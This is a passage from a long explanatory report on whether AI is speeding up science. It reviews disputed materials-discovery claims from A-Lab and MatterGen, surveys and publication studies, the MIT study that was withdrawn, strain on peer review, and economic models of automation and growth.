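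A-Lab's developers have since conceded part of this. In their *Author Correction*, which Dairaghi dates to January 2026, they explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had mistakenly been included in the training data. After re-examining the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. That leaves 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63%.

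The two sides still disagree about how often A-Lab made its target compounds. The re-examination was peer reviewed, which counts in its favour, but it relied on the same kind of evidence, X-ray patterns. Because X-rays scatter from electrons, these patterns may not clearly show whether two elements with similar numbers of electrons are in fixed places or mixed at random. Confirming a few of the disputed compounds with other techniques would be more persuasive than analysing the patterns again.

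The claim that A-Lab's materials were new has held up less well. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, a 2025 study, compared all 43 crystals in A-Lab's results, including partial successes, with the main catalogue of known crystals. An automatic search found a close geometric match for every one within seconds, and two were already in the catalogue with the same composition. A close match does not prove that two materials behave alike, but a laboratory could run this check before using a robot's time.

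The automation is still a real achievement. For 17 days, a machine chose recipes, made powders, measured them and adjusted its next attempt, and by its developers' revised count it succeeded more often than not. Even Leeman and colleagues were impressed that the full cycle could run without people. The group behind A-Lab has since changed how it reads X-ray patterns and now sends ambiguous ones to a human expert.

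A-Lab attempted 58 targets in 17 days. At that rate, it would need about 300 years to try all 381,000 materials that GNoME predicted to be stable. A hundred such laboratories could do it in three years, but most of the work would be wasted if the critics are right about those predictions. Until the predictions improve, better screening would probably help more than extra robots.

### Results and announcements since 2025

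Smaller searches have produced modest but clearer results. A team led by Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute used AI to screen oxides containing two other elements, spending about $2.50 on electricity per compound identified. The team removed candidates with rare or toxic elements, selected six targets, and reported one new crystal in 2024. Dairaghi reports that a collaboration led from Singapore found two more in the same family the following year. By then, screening added little to the cost of a discovery, but people still chose the finalists and confirmed the product.

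The problem that affected GNoME and A-Lab has also appeared in a newer kind of model. Microsoft's MatterGen, which its developers described in January 2025, generates crystals to match the properties a user wants. To demonstrate it, they had it design a very hard material, and a laboratory made one of its suggestions, an oxide with one tantalum atom for every two of chromium. The developers acknowledged that the two metals were disordered in the real sample.

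In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the sample was essentially a compound with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium that chemists had reported in 1971. That compound was in the data that the developers used to check whether MatterGen's proposed materials were new, but MatterGen had described the structure differently, and the check missed it.

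Juelsholt also reanalysed the X-ray data. The developers had assumed that the atoms did not move, which is physically impossible and distorted the estimated composition. With realistic movement included, tantalum made up about 43% of the metal atoms, closer to the 50% in the known compound than to the 33% MatterGen had proposed. The sample also contained about 10% chromium oxide as an impurity, not 2%. Juelsholt admits that the new estimate could also be inaccurate, because the developers did not describe their instrument fully.

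An exact composition can still be valuable if it performs better than similar ones, but this sample's resistance to compression was 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known compound. One example is not enough to tell how often MatterGen makes this mistake, but the developers presumably chose it because it was among their best.

Lila Sciences, Google DeepMind and Periodic Labs (a start-up co-founded by GNoME co-author Ekin Dogus Cubuk) have all announced plans to run the whole cycle in laboratories where AI directs the experiments. The plans are good evidence that investors and companies expect the approach to work, but not that it does. After A-Lab, even a count of new compounds should not be taken as proof. The more useful measures are how many products outside chemists have confirmed and whether any of them outperforms a material already in use.

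Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that AI will turn predictions into real materials only if it is combined with deep chemical insight, because data are scarce and synthesis is complex. The errors so far support them, since chemists caught each one by recognising a familiar structure. But much of that insight could be built into software. The 2025 check of A-Lab's crystals took seconds, and models could learn to predict disorder if developers gave them suitable data.

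### How far robots can replace technicians

A-Lab's robots work in an enclosure built around them and repeat a small set of movements, which suits a laboratory that makes thousands of similar powders. This setup is a poor fit for most university laboratories, where technicians use equipment designed for human hands, change tasks several times a day and repair whatever breaks. Companies hope that humanoid robots will be adaptable enough to do that work.

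Such a robot would also have to be very reliable, because most laboratory procedures have many steps. A robot that succeeds at each step 96% of the time and cannot correct mistakes will complete a synthesis with 20 handling steps only 44% of the time. A robot that notices it has dropped a vial can try again, but slight contamination of a powder is worse because it may go unnoticed and produce a false result.

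Robots will therefore probably take over repetitive jobs in purpose-built laboratories well before they replace a technician who does a bit of everything. Das points out that chemists also rely on tricks and habits that are hard to program. But a robot repeats a procedure far more consistently than a person, so a laboratory may be able to develop recipes that work without some of these tricks.

### From a new material to a product

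Successfully synthesizing MatterGen's oxide did little to establish whether it would be useful. To sell it as a hard coating, a company would first need a purer sample, then a way to apply it to a tool, evidence that it survives heat and wear, and a price below that of existing coatings. The company would probably not attempt any of this, because a known compound already resists compression better.

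The history of the lithium-ion battery shows how long these steps can take even for a good material. In 1980 John Goodenough's group reported that lithium cobalt oxide made an excellent battery electrode. But a battery needs two electrodes, and lithium metal, the obvious choice for the second, was dangerous. Akira Yoshino built a safer battery with a carbon-based electrode in 1985, and Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991. An AI that found the oxide instantly would not have shortened the 11 years between the 1980 report and the first sales.

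The discovery also didn't require a new compound, because chemists already knew of lithium cobalt oxide before they discovered its useful properties. In an earlier study of major advances, including lithium-ion batteries and high-temperature superconductors, Cheetham and Seshadri concluded that most came from exploring known compounds. If they are right, AI could do more for materials science by predicting the useful properties of the 200,000 crystals in the catalogue than by adding hundreds of thousands of untested ones.

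AI could also shorten the later stages. A self-driving laboratory can search for a cheaper recipe or a better partner material much as it searches for a compound, because each experiment produces a number it can try to improve. Durability tests are harder to speed up. Engineers can age a battery artificially by heating it or charging it repeatedly, but they cannot be certain that a design will last ten years in a car until some batteries have lasted that long.

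## Whether science as a whole is speeding up

AI has produced proofs, drug candidates and crystal structures, but these cases can't show whether science as a whole is making discoveries faster. Researchers have tried to measure this by asking scientists how much time they save, counting papers and citations, and looking for signs of progress in whole fields. These measures can easily give different results. A biologist who drafts a paper in two days instead of a week has saved time, and if she uses that time to write a second paper, she has also raised her output. But science advances only if one of the papers tells other scientists something true and useful that they didn't already know.

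Good evidence of faster discovery would come from counting results that other people have confirmed or used, and comparing that number with what it would have been without AI. For example, a funder could give AI tools to a randomly chosen half of a group of laboratories and count how many findings from each half had held up after five years. Economists could also check whether a field now needs fewer researchers to keep improving at the same rate, which would reverse the trend that Bloom, Jones and colleagues found. Most of the evidence so far is much weaker.

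### Hours saved

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026). On average, the scientists estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. Someone who can now do 40 hours of work in 33 could do about 21% more in a 40-hour week, provided every part of the work can expand equally.

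Checking AI's answers takes up some of the time it saves. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking is left with just over five.

Even the lower figure may be too high. Hall notes that Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The scientists also estimated the hours themselves, and METR's trial with software developers showed that such estimates can be badly wrong.

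*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), has a similar problem. It analysed messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Of those who also answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but people who sign up for an AI tool probably think better of AI than their colleagues do. The 251 respondents thought they completed research tasks nearly twice as fast with ChatGPT, according to *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* (UA.News). But over half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing, and doing these faster does not make an experiment finish sooner.

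### Why untested ideas pile up

About 41% of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise describes validation as the new bottleneck in science.

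A simple model of a queue shows how this happens. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month on average. Ideas arrive at random, and some tests take longer than others. The average time from idea to result, in months, is then:

1 ÷ (tests the laboratory can do per month − new ideas per month)

| New ideas per month | Tests completed per month | Average time from idea to result |
|---|---|---|
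| 8 | 8 | Half a month |
| 9 | 9 | 1 month |
| 9.5 | 9.5 | 2 months |
| 12 | 10 | Keeps getting longer |

If the number of ideas rises by only 19%, from 8 a month to 9.5, the wait becomes four times as long. The laboratory also completes 19% more tests, so the backlog can grow even while science speeds up. Above ten ideas a month, the number of tests stops rising, and after a year at 12 the laboratory has about 24 more ideas waiting.

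A laboratory with a long backlog can still make more discoveries if AI helps it choose which ideas to test, as a good predictive model does in the search for new materials. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, so it can't show whether this is happening. Codreanu expects faster progress in computational fields, where researchers can test ideas on a computer.

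### More papers

The website arXiv, where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, received 230,322 papers in the first eight months of 2026. That was 26.8% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*. Listings in mathematics rose by 33.5%. The share of mathematics authors who posted at least ten papers in the first eight months of the year more than doubled, from 0.21% to 0.49%.

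To find out how unusual the rise in mathematics was, Nee and colleagues built a weighted average of other fields that had closely tracked mathematics since 2018. Mathematics stayed within 2% of this average each year from 2022 to 2025, but was 11.9% above the average in 2026. The timing fits the sudden improvement in AI's mathematical ability, but the method can't identify the cause. The 11.9% gap also isn't an estimate of AI's whole effect, because AI probably raised output in the comparison fields too.

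Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the effect on individual authors. They used software to detect AI-written text in abstracts, and compared each author's output before and after their first flagged paper. Relative to authors who had not adopted AI, the output of those who had rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv (a similar site for biology) and 60% on SSRN (mainly for the social sciences).

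But *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this method would find a rise even if AI had no effect. Suppose the detector flags 30% of papers at random. The months before an author's first flagged paper contain no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to be months when the author posted few papers. Later months aren't selected this way, so output seems to rise. In the simplest version of the model, it appears to rise by about 43%, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43.

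Renault and colleagues then tested this on real papers. Their reconstruction of the original analysis gave an average rise of roughly 43%. They got about 45% when they flagged abstracts containing the words "data", "paper" or "find", and about 35% when they flagged papers at random. Even when they ran the AI detector on papers from before ChatGPT, output appeared to rise by about 12%. AI may well help scientists write more papers, but this method can't measure how many more, because flagging the word "data" gives much the same result.

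### Who uses AI, and what they study

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, the largest study of AI and scientific careers, covers 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. It scored 0.875 when checked against experts' labels, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Much of this AI was older machine learning, so the results are only a rough guide to the effects of chatbots and agents.

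Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and began to lead research projects 1.37 years earlier. AI may not be the cause of these differences. A well-funded laboratory with good programmers and plenty of data would probably publish more anyway, and is also more likely to use AI.

Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers were similar and still found an advantage for those who used AI. That removes some of the problem, but scientists with equal records can differ in ambition, funding or choice of subject, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. The estimates have also changed a lot between versions of the study. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, cite an earlier version in which AI users published only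 67% more papers but became team leaders four years sooner.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its farthest paper, and the median distance was 4.63% shorter for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that fewer of them were building on each other's work.

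This comparison is not enough to support Hao and colleagues' conclusion that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study. The range shrinks only if AI papers replace work on other subjects, because if scientists write them in addition to their other work, science as a whole covers at least as wide a range as before. Shared vocabulary might also explain part of the gap, since two papers that mention neural networks are similar in that respect even if they study different topics.

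Some replacement is plausible, though. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster where data are abundant, and a scientist who moves to such a topic has to leave another. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas.

Individual AI papers do not seem less original than other papers. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, scored more than a million papers for creativity, based on their novelty and later citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining earlier ideas in unusual ways, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem did relatively better at introducing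 new concepts.

This could be true even if scientists were studying a narrower range of topics. A hundred teams could each combine AI with the same large database in an original way, while nobody studied questions that have no database. Ding and colleagues' result also has the selection problem, and AI papers may attract citations partly because AI is fashionable.

### The argument that output can outrun progress

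Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI might even slow science down. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they describe a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers has grown exponentially while several indicators of progress have stagnated or fallen. For instance, disruptive discoveries make up a smaller share of papers than they used to, and Nobel Prizes increasingly go to work from decades ago. They accept that the gap opened before AI was widely used, and blame a career system that rewards scientists for publishing a lot. They fear that AI will widen the gap by making papers easier to produce.

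Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that AI can damage the research itself. They collected more than 600 papers, across 30 fields, with errors in the use of machine learning. A common error is testing a model on data it was trained on, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Other scientists may then waste years building on the result. They also cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI, none of which had produced a clinically useful tool.

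Their deeper worry is that scientists will accept good predictions in place of understanding. Astronomers predicted the movements of the planets accurately for centuries with models that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the similar example of James Clerk Maxwell, who in the nineteenth century replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with four equations, which implied the existence of waves nobody had yet detected. An AI trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted those measurements perfectly without leading anyone to radio.

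The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. If the number of papers doubles and the number of disruptive ones stays the same, the disruptive share halves, but science still advances as fast as before. Producing more papers per breakthrough is wasteful, but the extra papers slow science down only if they take time, money or attention from better work.

The worry about prediction is persuasive for fields where scientists stop once a model fits the data. But accurate predictions can also help a theorist by showing exactly what a new theory has to explain. In mathematics, AI has done much more than add papers. Kapoor and Narayanan were writing in mid-2025. More than a year later, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is progress by any reasonable standard even if few people yet understand the proof.

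### Peer review under a flood of papers

Extra papers take up reviewers' time. AlphaSignal's *Why Three AI Labs Suddenly Started Building Scientific Infrastructure* reports that submissions to the leading AI conferences grew from 17,051 in 2020 to an estimated 73,883 in 2026. At three reviews per paper, that is about 170,000 more reviews a year. In theoretical computer science, a reviewer may need several days to check the proofs in one paper. AI did not cause all of this growth, since submissions were already rising quickly before ChatGPT.

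Peer review is therefore another queue in which one stage has sped up. Most reviewers are also authors, so if AI lets every author submit twice as many papers, each of them has to review twice as many. Otherwise, each paper will get shorter or fewer reviews.

Reviewers in a hurry can also no longer take complex prose as a sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with higher quality, as judged by review scores and later publication, in papers written without AI, but with lower quality in AI-assisted papers.

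Some papers written mostly by AI already pass peer review. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that Carl, an AI system from the company Autoscience Institute, submitted four papers to an AI conference. Reviewers who did not know the author was an AI accepted three of them, although people had helped with the papers to varying degrees. The accepted papers may have deserved it, but because AI papers are so cheap to produce, authors also have good reason to submit weak ones in the hope that some will be accepted.

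AI might also help with the reviewing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with about 31,000 preprints posted in 2024. The researchers emailed authors AI-written feedback on half of the preprints and sent nothing for the rest. The feedback raised the number of revisions in the following month by 12.55%. Since few authors revise a paper in any given month, this came to one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effect was clearest among authors early in their careers and those outside English-speaking countries, who may find it harder to get comments from colleagues.

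Random assignment makes this much better evidence of causation than the publication studies. But revising a paper is different from making a discovery, and some authors may have revised only because an email reminded them of the paper.

### The study that MIT disowned

For about six months, economists seemed to have a randomised study of how AI affects scientific discovery. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper about a large company that had supposedly given its scientists, in random order, an AI tool for designing materials. Scientists with the tool appeared to discover 44% more materials. The best researchers nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little, apparently because the best were better at judging which of the AI's suggestions to test.

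The paper seemed to avoid the main weaknesses of other studies. Giving scientists AI in random order would rule out the possibility that better scientists had chosen to use it, and the study counted new materials, which are closer to real progress than papers are. Other writing soon cited it, including *A new golden age of discovery*, a policy essay from the same month.

In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research, and that the paper should be withdrawn. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), which had mentioned the study about two weeks earlier, now carries an editor's note about MIT's statement.

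None of the paper's figures should count as evidence, and neither should its appealing claim that AI helps the best scientists most. AI may still help materials scientists, but the paper is not evidence either way. It became so influential within weeks, despite having one author and using company data that readers could not inspect, which shows how little other causal evidence there was.

### What productivity figures can show

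If AI were greatly speeding up innovation, the effect might show up in national statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. This is fairly good evidence that AI has not yet caused a huge jump in productivity across the economy.

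Output per hour is very poor evidence about the speed of discovery. A battery material discovered in 2026 may not affect output until the late 2030s, if it takes as long to reach the market as lithium cobalt oxide did. Some discoveries, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, may never show up in the figure because nobody buys or sells them. A rise would also be hard to interpret, because output per hour changes with the business cycle, and a company can raise it without inventing anything, for example by using AI to answer customers' questions.

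Blekhman compares AI in science to the earlier "productivity paradox", when businesses bought computers for years before economists could find much benefit in the statistics. The comparison is a good reason not to conclude too much from one weak year, but it doesn't show that a boom is coming, because a technology that never raised productivity would look the same at this stage.

Even over decades, the growth rate may reveal little about AI's effect on research. Codreanu and colleagues note that US output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, a period that includes the spread of electricity, antibiotics and computers. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI could be as important as any of these and still only keep growth from falling. To detect AI's contribution in that case, economists would have to measure how much research each field now needs for a given improvement,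 counting the work done by AI agents as well as by people.

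## How the slowest steps limit innovation across the economy

Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links kept US growth near 2% a year while technology improved so much. Weak links are necessary steps that improve slowly and hold back everything else. People with desktop computers now have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

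If Jones is right, AI could take over most research and still speed up innovation only gradually. Other economists have built a model in which growth explodes within six years. The two sides agree on more than their results suggest, and most of the difference comes from a few assumptions.

### Why a free task adds only a limited amount

Jones builds on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory. The theory is named after the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026), a loss that better engines would not have prevented.

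Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, express the idea as an equation. Output, Y, depends on the amount of each task that people and machines do, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = [Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and the tasks are complements if it is below 1. The equation is easiest to follow when σ is 1/2, because it then becomes:

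Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …)

With two tasks and two units of each, output is 1. If machines supply an unlimited amount of the first task, its term disappears and output rises to 2. It can't rise further until somebody does more of the second task.

More generally, if a task accounts for a share s of all costs, an unlimited free supply of it multiplies output by:

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 1/2, this is 1/(1−s). Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Jones concluded in a May 2026 talk that it would make Americans just 2% richer.

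The table shows how much output multiplies for other shares and other values of σ.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and assume that cognitive work, which they define as anything a remote worker could do on a computer, accounts for a third of GDP. Under these assumptions, AI that did all of this work for free would raise output by less than a fifth.

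This calculation holds the amount of every other task fixed, although people whose work became free could do something else. In Jones and Tonetti's example, manual workers also earn a third of GDP. If every former office worker took up manual work and was equally good at it, the supply of manual labour would double and output would rise by about 48%. Many would be worse at it, so the gain is probably between the two figures.

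The history of computers is good evidence that σ is below 1. If businesses could easily replace other inputs with computing power, they would have spent a growing share of their costs on it as its price fell. Instead, the share of US private business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti also cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3. Some recent estimates are as high as 0.7, but even these imply that σ is below 1, because this elasticity is an upper limit for σ in Jones and Tonetti's model.

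### The same calculation for a research project

The six stages of research can be weak links too. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with each stage starting when the previous one ends. The total time is then the sum of the stages' durations, which corresponds to σ = 1/2. Each row of the table shows the result if AI makes one more stage instant.

| Stage that becomes instant | Weeks it used to take | Weeks left in the project | Pace compared with the start |
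|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 1 |
| Build | 20 | 80 | 1.25 times |
| Analyse | 15 | 65 | 1.5 times |
| Communicate | 10 | 55 | 1.8 times |
| Design | 10 | 45 | 2.2 times |
| Run | 40 | 5 | 20 times |
| Decide | 5 | 0 | No limit |

When AI has made four of the six stages instant, research goes only about twice as fast. Making the fifth instant too makes it 20 times as fast. A small speed-up today is therefore weak evidence against a large one later. But if experiments can't go faster, making all the other stages instant makes research only 2.5 times as fast.

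Some research is less flexible than this example, because the people who save time on one stage can't help with another. A drug company with a full schedule of clinical trials, for instance, may gain almost nothing from faster chemistry.

Benjamin Jones, another growth economist, applied the idea of weak links to research in 2025. Bazzichi and colleagues summarise his conclusion as a form of Baumol's cost disease, in which the research steps that are hardest to improve limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas.

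### When machines produce the ideas as well

As factories get more productive, their goods become cheaper, and people spend a growing share of their income on services whose productivity has hardly changed, such as live concerts or nursing. The economy's growth then increasingly depends on the parts that improve slowly. This effect is called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol.

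In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones used Baumol's idea to examine Good's intelligence explosion. They argued that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and showed that this dependence can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas. Clancy explains in *What if we could automate invention?* that growth accelerates rapidly in their model only if invention is fully automated. If people keep an important enough part of the work, growth stays steady.

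This result shows what could happen, but not when. Aghion, Jones and Jones took the pace of automation as given and assumed that neither people nor machines improved at any particular task. To estimate when these effects might occur, Jones and Tonetti first had to measure how automation had affected growth in the past.

### How much past growth came from automation

A company gains nothing on the day it replaces a worker with a machine if it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps getting better and the worker would have improved much more slowly. Jones and Tonetti therefore split productivity growth (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) into two parts:

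general improvement, including people's + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate)

For US private business from 1950 to 2023, this comes to:

−0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6% ≈ 1.2% a year

Almost all the productivity growth came from machines improving faster than people at the tasks they did, but it also depended on machines taking over more tasks. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth would have disappeared, according to Jones and Tonetti. Machines did only about a third of tasks in 1950, and people's slower improvement at the other tasks would have limited growth.

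The weakest part of this work is the count of tasks. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks and estimate how far companies had automated each one in different decades. It put the automated share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which implies that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate were half as high, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the main finding would almost disappear.

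Jones and Tonetti's estimates have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, they estimated that machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people in every sector they studied, and by March they had lowered this to 3. We can be fairly confident that past growth relied heavily on machines taking over new tasks, but not that the share was exactly 87%.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

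Jones and Tonetti's model of the future contains a feedback loop. Research produces ideas, which improve machines faster than they improve people. Companies then give machines more tasks, which raises output, and a fixed share of that output pays for more research. In the model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so machines take over tasks in laboratories and factories at the same pace.

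They simulate two cases. In one, AI continues the pattern of automation in US business as a whole. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The figures for growth and income come from Jones's talk in May, which used newer simulations than the March paper did.

| | AI continues past automation | Machines everywhere improve as in the computer industry |
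|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | Rises from 2% a year to about 3% late in the century | 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040 |
| Income compared with the old trend | 4% higher in 2040 and 15% higher in 2060 | 1.5 times as high in 2030 and 3.2 times in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Income becomes infinite, but not until after 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, since it includes no limits on land or energy. If people always have to do a few per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slow case, however, these futures look the same for about 75 years, so during that time we could not tell from growth figures whether some work will always need people.

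The fast case had not begun by late 2026. Its simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4%, about twice the latest annual growth in US output per hour. If machines start to improve that fast everywhere, they will do so later than the simulation assumes, so the dates in the table will be too early.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate the strength of the whole loop, which they call Φ (phi). When machines' share of income is stable, it is roughly:

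Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth rate of output

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. In the March paper, Φ is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. A small measurement error could be enough to put the slow case above 1. If machines took over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7%, Φ would be about 1.1, but the explosion would still be about 400 years away by Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the timing. So for this century, how fast machines take over tasks matters more than whether growth eventually explodes.

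Conversable Economist suggests that even if GDP grows slowly, AI-based research could benefit people more by improving their health than by raising output. For example, a drug that gives people ten more healthy years might add very little to GDP.

### Research sectors that speed one another up

Jones and Tonetti treat all ideas as a single stock. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead divides research into sectors, where progress in one helps progress in others. Better AI software can design better chips, for example, and better chips let companies run more automated software researchers. In the model, research also raises output, which pays for more research and computing power.

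Growth explodes if these two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that for this to happen, each dollar the economy spends on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

Suppose that 1% more AI and other machinery raises output by 0.5% directly and by another 0.6% through the research it makes possible. The total rise of 1.1% pays for a further increase in machinery of more than 1%, so each round of growth is larger than the last. If ideas got harder to find and the research added only 0.4%, each round would be smaller than the last and the extra growth would fade.

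To apply their condition, Davidson and colleagues need only labour's share of income, the rate at which returns diminish in each research sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each. They find that:

- AI would have to do only 13% of the tasks that people now do, spread equally across all sectors, for growth to become explosive.
- At 8%, the economy's long-run growth rate would already double.
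- Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating one in the production of goods and services, because returns have diminished much more slowly in chip research.

In their best-known simulation, income becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. This is striking because AI companies already use agents for much of their software research, and 5% of other tasks sounds like a small share.

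But the calculation leaves out weak links. Davidson and colleagues set σ at 1 between tasks, so more of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. In Jones's example, unlimited software adds only 2% to GDP when σ is 1/2, but it would make output infinite if σ were 1. The 13% threshold also depends on setting σ at 1. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks are important and that growth just above their threshold might take many decades to explode. One of them, Anton Korinek, now works on economics at Anthropic, though he did this research while at the University of Virginia.

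### Why faster automation can overcome bottlenecks

When tasks are complements, extra AI workers become less useful as more of them do the tasks AI can already do. In the example above, output might rise by 1.1% in the first round but by only 0.8% several rounds later, and the explosion would gradually end. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". They show that it need not prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, because each new task gives the extra AI workers something useful to do and lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks.

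Jones and Tonetti's equations lead to a similar conclusion. As long as machines' share of income is stable, growth in income per person is roughly:

people's rate of improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

The table uses their values of 0.5% for people's improvement and 0.3 for σ. It leaves out a small negative term for other influences on productivity, so the first row is slightly higher than actual growth.

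| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Time until half of them are gone | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, as in US business since 1950 | 41 years | 2.9% |
| 4%, as in the computer industry | 17 years | 6.2% |
| 10% | 7 years | 15% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 29% |

Someone can therefore accept that weak links matter and still expect very fast growth, but only if they believe machines will take over the remaining human tasks about ten times as fast as they have since 1950. These tasks are also likely to be the hardest to automate, since companies have had a long time to automate the easier ones.

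### Where the two sides disagree

Jones and Tonetti have better evidence than Davidson and colleagues on how replaceable tasks are. Estimates of σ are well below 1, and Davidson and colleagues do not dispute that bottlenecks exist. But a slightly higher σ would not resolve their disagreement. At the past pace of automation, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases growth in the table only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

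The order in which machines take over tasks matters more. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation can't advance faster in research than in the rest of the economy. This fits poorly with what has happened so far, since agents write most of the code at AI companies while people still do nearly all nursing and building work. Davidson and colleagues' simulation is more realistic because it allows for this difference, but it goes beyond the evidence by assuming that AI does all software research, including choosing the research questions.

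If software research runs ahead of everything else, AI could improve very quickly without transforming the economy. Someone would still have to build factories, install equipment and look after patients. If AI can soon do these jobs too, the result is close to the explosion that Davidson and colleagues describe. Otherwise, the physical work limits how fast the economy can change.

### Whether past automation is a good guide

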